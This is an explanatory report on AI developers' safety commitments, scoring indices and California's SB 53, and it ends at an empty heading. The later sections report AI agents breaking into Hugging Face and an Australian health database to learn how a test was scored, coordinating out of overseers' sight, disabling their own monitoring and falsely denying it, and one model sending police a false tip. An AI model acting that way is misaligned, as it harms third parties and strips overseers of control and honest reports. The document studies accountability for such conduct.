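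## Voluntary commitments by AI developers and the attempts to score them

AI developers made safety commitments to governments in 2023 and 2024 without accepting any equivalent of the annual audits that the Digital Services Act requires. Researchers have since tried to score how well the companies kept these commitments, mostly using documents the companies wrote.

### What the companies promised

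Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous abilities and flaws, a practice known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
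3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests.
7. Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI against major problems such as climate change and cancer.

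Only the sixth promise required companies to tell the public anything. The July signatories also limited their promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this meant a company did not have to report on a model slightly weaker than a competitor's best. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) called it a key design flaw that the White House created no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done.

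In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the largest American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

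The Seoul signatories promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to publish safety frameworks. They also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments help to assess the risks. They could keep details from the public if disclosure "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. These promises were voluntary too, and no country enforced them.

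At the first summit, held in England in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For example, they split the promise to study risks to society into four indicators, including whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team and whether it takes steps to protect children.

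Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only evidence that the company had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. This is only moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed the disagreement partly to the vague wording of the promises.

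The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores also varied widely between promises:

| Promise | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
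| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on major problems | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The average score for model weights depends on Palantir's score. The paper's introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero and gives an average of 17%. The detailed results give Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23%. Either way, this promise had the least public evidence behind it.

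The top result is less impressive than it looks because Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking to companies that had nothing to watermark, having made no models that produce sound or images. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average would fall from 53% to 47%.

All 16 companies publicly reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. All five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The forum's six members averaged 74% across all the promises, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

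These scores can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to what was promised. Some indicators were also easy to satisfy. Every company scored a point for joining a forum on AI safety because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute.

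### Why a zero is not a missed ad

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept part of a promise. It does not prove that the company broke it. Two invented companies show how the scores can mislead in both directions:

| | What it does with its model weights | What it publishes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Keeps them on an isolated network that six people can use | Nothing | 0 |
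| Company B | Keeps them on a server that most staff can use | A detailed description of strict controls | 1 |

Company A kept its promise and may have had a good reason not to describe its defences, since a description could help a thief. Company B scored higher than Company A even though its security is worse.

The 2022 audit of Facebook's archive produced firmer evidence, because each missed ad was known to have run and to belong in the archive. A zero for model security is more like searching the archive for an advertiser and finding nothing, since the advertiser may have run hundreds of undeclared ads or none.

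Public reporting is the one commitment that outsiders can check directly, because companies promised to publish the information. If a company released a model that the commitments covered and published no safety evaluation, an outsider could see that it had broken its promise. The researcher might still have missed a document. Wang and colleagues noted that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several pages deep.

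### Two indices that are updated regularly

Wang and colleagues assessed the companies once. Two other groups repeat their own assessments, so readers can follow changes over time, although both groups have changed their methods.

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported an average score of 40 out of 100 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

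The fall came partly from a stricter test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. But companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

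The second index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each heading. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed.

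The institute counts news reports and documented harms as well as companies' own publications, so a company can't raise its grade just by publishing more. Its method also involves more judgement. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, whereas Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with their reasons. Some headings reflect the institute's own priorities, such as whether a company has answered the institute's survey and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

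One of the university researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job in October 2025 at Google, which is one of the companies in the transparency index. Klyman had helped to lead the index and had also worked on the White House study. Wan and colleagues wrote that they had finalised all the scores before he left the project, and that Rishi Bommasani had independently reviewed his contributions. Bommasani also co-wrote both studies. A Stanford fellowship supported his work on the White House study.

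| Company | White House promises (evidence to end of 2024) | Transparency index (December 2025) | Safety index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83%, first of 16 | Middle group, down 14 points | C, second of nine |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group, down 5 points | C+, first |
| Google | 77% | Middle group, down 6 points | C, third |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group, down 29 points | D+, fourth |
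| IBM | 53% | 95 out of 100, first of 13 | Not graded |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group, down 37 points | F, last |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 out of 100, joint last | F, seventh |

Many of the disagreements come from what each group chose to measure. In the transparency index, 34 of the 100 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as training data, labour and energy, so a developer could publish excellent safety tests and still lose a third of the points. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, were consistently more open about these resources.

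Whether Meta appears to have become more transparent depends on the index. Its transparency score halved between 2024 and 2025, but it rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index, whose panel credited a more detailed safety framework.

Neither index tests whether the companies' statements are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

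It did, however, record whether companies kept one promise. The Seoul signatories had committed to publishing safety frameworks. Seven of the nine companies in the safety index had signed, either by name or through a parent company (Zhipu now trades as Z.ai). By June 2026, two years after signing, five of the seven had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Because the list of signatories is public, identifying a missing framework is much closer to finding a missed ad than giving a company zero for security is. The index still gave companies without a framework some credit for having signed relevant commitments.

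### Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model, because Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had promised that its reports on such models would include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

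| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published or said |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Released the model, with no card |
| April 3 | 9 | Said the release was "experimental" and that safety tests had already taken place |
| April 16 | 22 | Published a short model card |
| April 28 | 34 | Added a 17-page document with results of specific safety tests |
| Late June | About 90 | Published a longer technical report |
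| August 29 | 157 | Confirmed that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model |

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that experimental releases let the company collect feedback from a limited launch, and that it would publish a model card at the full launch. But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

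The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), contains little about danger. It has a full page of benchmark scores comparing the model with its competitors. It lists tests under Google's safety framework among the evaluations carried out, but gives no results for them. Other safety results are reported only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model's rate of breaking Google's safety policies in text was 3.6 percentage points lower, which could mean a fall from 4% to 0.4% or from 34% to 30.4%.

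Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US think tank, called Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding results until a model's full release. Google had already said that it tested the model before release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish one fuller report for each family of models.

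In its April 28 update, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" progress in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers but named none until August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of a breach of trust. Google then identified Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had also shared the model with the AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

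The parliamentarians argued in their letter, published by PauseAI UK as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), that a model is deployed once "anyone on the internet" can use it, whatever the company calls it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for future safety reports and name the testers of each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

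Google's defence is stronger on timing than on outside testing. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. None of the passages that critics quoted set a deadline for publishing the results. But Google had also promised to explain whether governments took part in the testing. Reporters asked about this in April, and Google took almost five months to answer.

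Outsiders could catch this omission because the release was public. Anyone can list the models a company has launched and check which ones have a card, much as Mozilla checked ads it had seen against the platforms' archives. The dispute is then about definitions, as it was with political ads. Google called its model experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", although the company described it as more capable than an earlier model whose risks it had reported. A similar dispute over wording arose about GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026, when California's law applied.

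Developers other than Google published late too. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool also appeared 22 days after the release, and xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 by late August 2025, more than a month after launching it.

### Commitments that companies rewrote

A company can change a commitment rather than break it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. It also stopped treating persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, as a risk to assess before release. Experts were divided, and some praised OpenAI for setting out its policies more clearly.

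By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had replaced its pledge with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had effectively removed the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

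The companies that gave a reason pointed to competition. They argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, it loses its influence and the dangerous model may appear anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because every company can now wait for another to move first.

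The frameworks became more detailed during the same period, as companies prepared for new laws in the United States and Europe. An auditor who only counted the topics in each framework would have recorded an improvement. Checking whether companies followed their current frameworks would also have missed the deleted pledges. To detect these deletions, auditors need copies of the old text. Le Pochat's team had asked Facebook to preserve old versions of its advertising rules, and it would help if AI developers did the same with their frameworks.

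### Transparency reports borrowed from social media

In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed a standard transparency report for AI developers in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*. They took the idea from social media companies, which had begun publishing such reports after outsiders documented harm on their platforms. They wanted AI developers to adopt the practice while their industry was still young.

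The proposal was also meant to avoid the weaknesses of the earlier reports, such as Facebook's German report, for which the company had chosen its own counting rule. Someone other than the developer would specify the contents, and every company would report in the same form. The template was the transparency index's original 100 indicators. Many of these overlapped with what governments were beginning to require, so one report might satisfy several governments and reduce the cost of compliance.

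The index applied the idea almost at once in its May 2024 edition, for which 14 companies submitted reports. On average, each company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. The average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because the researchers asked companies for information instead of relying on what was already public.

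The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and only seven submitted reports, a response rate of 30%, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral, which had taken part in 2024, did not submit reports. The researchers wrote reports for six companies from public information and used AI agents to search for documents they might have overlooked.

Wan and colleagues wrote that European legislators drew on the first edition of the index for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, and that the sponsors of a bill in the US Congress also drew on it. Standardized public reporting remains rare, however. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warned that, under both voluntary commitments and recent laws, information increasingly goes to recipients "behind closed doors".

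### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary promises can start quickly. Those of the first seven companies took effect immediately in July 2023, almost two and a half years before California's SB 53 came into force. Lawyers at the firm DWT made this argument at the time in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), writing that the promises provided "some measure of accountability" while binding rules went through the legislative process.

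Voluntary commitments can also cross borders. The companies that signed in Seoul came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and no single legislature could have bound them all. Wang and colleagues added that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and concentrate on something other than reducing their legal risk. The freedom to try different methods matters in a young field, where a law might require a test that is obsolete within a year.

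Some voluntary practices later became law. In Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and at the White House they promised to publish reports on their models. SB 53 now requires both. The largest developers already had documents they could adapt, so legislators could point to existing practice when opponents called the duties unworkable. Legislators have this advantage only if they act before the practice declines, as participation in the transparency index did within a year.

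Voluntary commitments can also delay legislation. Meta's staff planned to use voluntary advertiser verification to gain time with regulators, and a government that announces a list of signatories may feel less pressure to legislate. No comparable internal documents show AI developers doing this, but Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

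They recommended commitments that are specific, suited to each company's business and publicly checkable. For example, signatories could report after six months on what they had done about each commitment. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its commitments, so the format is workable, although the company decides what to include. The US government had taken a step towards tailored commitments in 2024, when it secured some against sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft received different obligations because they run different platforms.

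## Mandated AI disclosure: California's SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks and model reports compulsory and introduced incident reports and penalties. By the end of July 2026, seven months after the law took effect, a disputed model release and a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents had exposed weaknesses in its wording.

### What the law requires

SB 53 followed a stricter bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 relied on transparency instead, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch".

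The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It calls these companies frontier developers, and "large" ones if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets four main reporting duties:

| What the developer must report | Who must report it | Who sees it | Deadline |
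|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models internally | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
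| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and the reasons for the change. That makes it harder to delete a pledge quietly, although the law doesn't require developers to keep the old version online. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

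Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

The public will learn little from the incident reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027. If the first report includes four incidents, readers won't know which companies reported them or how many others went unreported. Anyone can report an incident to the office, but outsiders rarely see what happens inside a developer.

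SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who, with reasonable cause, report a violation to the attorney general, but only if those employees are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model in that category might help someone carry out damaging cyberattacks, especially on a large scale.

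OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan, these were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke both its framework and SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, it said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify its intention.

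The two readings lead to the same result for most models. They differ only when a model is dangerous at hacking but can't work alone for long, and OpenAI classified this model that way.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason for doubt but not proof, since a benchmark might test shorter tasks than the framework was meant to cover.

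Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He suggested that OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. California sued OpenAI in November, in a complaint that centred on the Hugging Face attack. No court has settled what the framework's wording meant.

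### Who may interpret a rule that the company wrote

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework but has no procedure for deciding what an unclear framework means. In practice, the developer interprets it first, when it decides whether a model is ready for release. The attorney general can sue if they disagree, and a judge would then decide. The Midas Project can publicise its own reading but can't sue under SB 53.

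A judge would have to decide whether the explanation OpenAI published on the day of the release described how it already understood its rule or invented an exception. OpenAI's internal records from before the release would be better evidence than that explanation. In a hypothetical parallel, a laboratory requires staff handling strong acids to wear a respirator. An inspector finds someone without one, and the manager says the rule applies only in unventilated rooms. The inspector could test this by checking whether staff wore respirators in ventilated rooms before her visit.

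Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But they also hesitate to punish someone under an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI's.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers only a developer's statements, not its duty to comply with its framework. A developer that honestly misread its own rule could therefore still have violated the law, though a court might set a lower penalty.

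Facebook's definition of political advertising also left room for honest disagreement, but Facebook was applying it to other people's ads, while OpenAI was applying its own rule to its own product when a release depended on the result. Developers gain from writing vague commitments if the state accepts whatever reading they offer afterwards, but they have a reason to promise less if it always chooses the strictest one. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the law already required very little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

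### Why the Hugging Face attack was reported to fall outside the law

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules.

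The agents' models being unreleased was not the problem. SB 53 covers frontier models from the start of training, and its incident form asks whether a model was in internal use. The obstacle was the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

| Kind of event in the definition | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No. Nobody reported a death or injury |
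| A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm | No. The attack was the right kind of conduct, but the known harm was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported a death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

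The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft put the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths. The law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the causes, and it counts damage to intangible property such as data. But the five datasets would have to account for an average of more than $200 million in damage to exceed $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count.

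The deception rule is the only one that doesn't require physical or financial harm. It excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion might not apply because the agents were taking a hacking test, which is not obviously designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

Two other conditions would be harder to satisfy. The agents must have used deception against OpenAI itself, but they may not have needed to if, as the California Attorney General alleges, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of their activity. Their conduct must also have shown a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define "materially increased." A prosecutor could argue that a joint attack by hundreds of agents on another company meets this standard, while OpenAI could answer that the attack came nowhere near killing 50 people.

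Cases that OpenAI disclosed in October fit this part of the definition better. Agents working inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring during ordinary work rather than in a test, and one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). But OpenAI said the agents had treated routine instructions as permission. If so, they might have disabled the monitoring openly, and the only deception would have been the later denial. The developer makes the first decision about whether to report such a case, and outsiders can't check that decision because the reports are confidential.

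### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The public then found out in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face |
| Early August | OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had exchanged messages without human involvement |
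| August | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation |
| August 26 | OpenAI reported that its models had also compromised parts of its own research systems |
| September 23 | News organisations reported that OpenAI's AI had entered an Australian government health database and tried to breach other targets |
| October 16 | OpenAI's published total of cases in which its agents had misbehaved reached 19 |
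| November 16 | California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control |

Under the prevailing reading of SB 53, OpenAI didn't have to disclose the attack it announced in July. But the victim, Hugging Face, already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret without Hugging Face's cooperation. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an incident that only its own staff had noticed.

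METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early news stories had referred to two models, which is consistent with METR's figures because a company can run many agents on one model.

METR also reconsidered the agents' goal. Hugging Face's investigation had indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This could affect the remedy, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that was looking for the scoring criteria. Few outsiders could have established either point, since OpenAI held most of the evidence of what the agents wrote and did.

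Xinhua reported that OpenAI said the incident had not affected "customer data", while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could have concluded that nobody's data was involved.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, a much longer wait than Hugging Face had. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

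SB 53 would probably not have shortened that wait. Without a death or injury, the breach was unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to inform California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law contains no general duty to tell the victim. The office may pass reports to other California agencies and the federal government, but the statute doesn't mention foreign governments. Data breach laws may require separate notice.

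The 15-day period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company that barely monitors its agents could therefore lawfully report an attack months after it happens, while one that monitors them closely might have to report it within about two weeks. A regulator who checked only whether reports were on time would see no difference between the two companies.

The state's figures allow a first estimate of how complete OpenAI's public disclosure was. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents:

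- Completeness = incidents disclosed ÷ incidents known to the company = 27 ÷ 80 = 34%

Since OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents, the share disclosed publicly would be slightly lower than 34%. The two counts may also use different definitions. OpenAI could have left out cases in which an agent briefly left its test environment and did nothing harmful. If the 27 incidents are all among the 80, 34% is probably the upper limit for the share of all incidents that were publicly disclosed, because there may be others that OpenAI never noticed.

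### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. Earlier that month, on August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by AI agents.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Because this definition covers potential breaches, a state would not have to wait for anyone to get hurt.

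Several events show what this definition would add and what it would still miss. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the attempted library hack and the false police tip, citing news reports for both.

| Event | SB 53 as enacted | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents access datasets at Hugging Face | Reported to fall outside | Covered |
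| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health database | Probably outside | Probably covered |
| OpenAI's AI tries to hack a university's digital library | Probably outside | Covered if confidential information was at risk |
| OpenAI agents compromise OpenAI's own systems | Covered only if they deceived OpenAI and showed greater catastrophic risk | Outside, because there is no third party |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Probably outside | Outside, because it bypassed no security controls |

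The proposal covers the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI much better than it covers some others. It would leave out an attack on the developer's own systems, which could be more dangerous than a break-in at another company if agents gained control of the computers that train and monitor them.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which would exempt most new companies. Kimura also accepted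 that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether legislators had time to act on it. The Paypers' November summary of state laws, *New York RAISE Act* (2026), still described California's duties as publishing frameworks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents within 15 days. That suggests legislators had not adopted OpenAI's changes.

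SB 53's review process may not close the gap either. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the statute doesn't require it to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident.

### California's lawsuit

Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16.

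The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so the state could still try to cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies". That would violate SB 53 only if the policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework.

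SB 53's rule against misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, statements about compliance with their frameworks. A reassurance about ordinary test security might not be covered. The older law has no such limit, which may explain why the state relied on it.

The state calls OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring and secure testing misleading. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were outside the test environment and misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI knew the test environment was flawed, and that it deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models while keeping them in its public ones.

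Removing safeguards for a test can be legitimate, because a developer can't measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. But secure containment then matters much more, and the state's case is that OpenAI told the public its containment was sound.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also uses OpenAI's later publications against the company. The complaint cites its disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This evidence helps show that the risk is real, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were false when it made them, which depends on what the company knew at the time.

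OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to its technical reports, the independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new method of identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

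The state, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Both accounts may be partly right, because a company can publish a great deal and still choose what to leave out. A subpoena is supposed to remove that choice, but the state was still asking for the full list when it sued, almost seven weeks after serving the September subpoena.

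Pusateri's complaint that California had singled out OpenAI has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days of OpenAI's announcement. On November 12, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They could not have sued under SB 53, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money it obtained improperly, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. As in Meta's case in Washington State, the total would depend on how the court counts violations:

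- Counting 80 incidents: 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000
- Counting an invented 1 million people who read a misleading statement: 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion

SB 53's higher maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may therefore not be the greater threat. The order to change OpenAI's practices could also matter more than the penalty, particularly if it required the company to give the state a complete record of incidents.

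### New York, Illinois and the European Union

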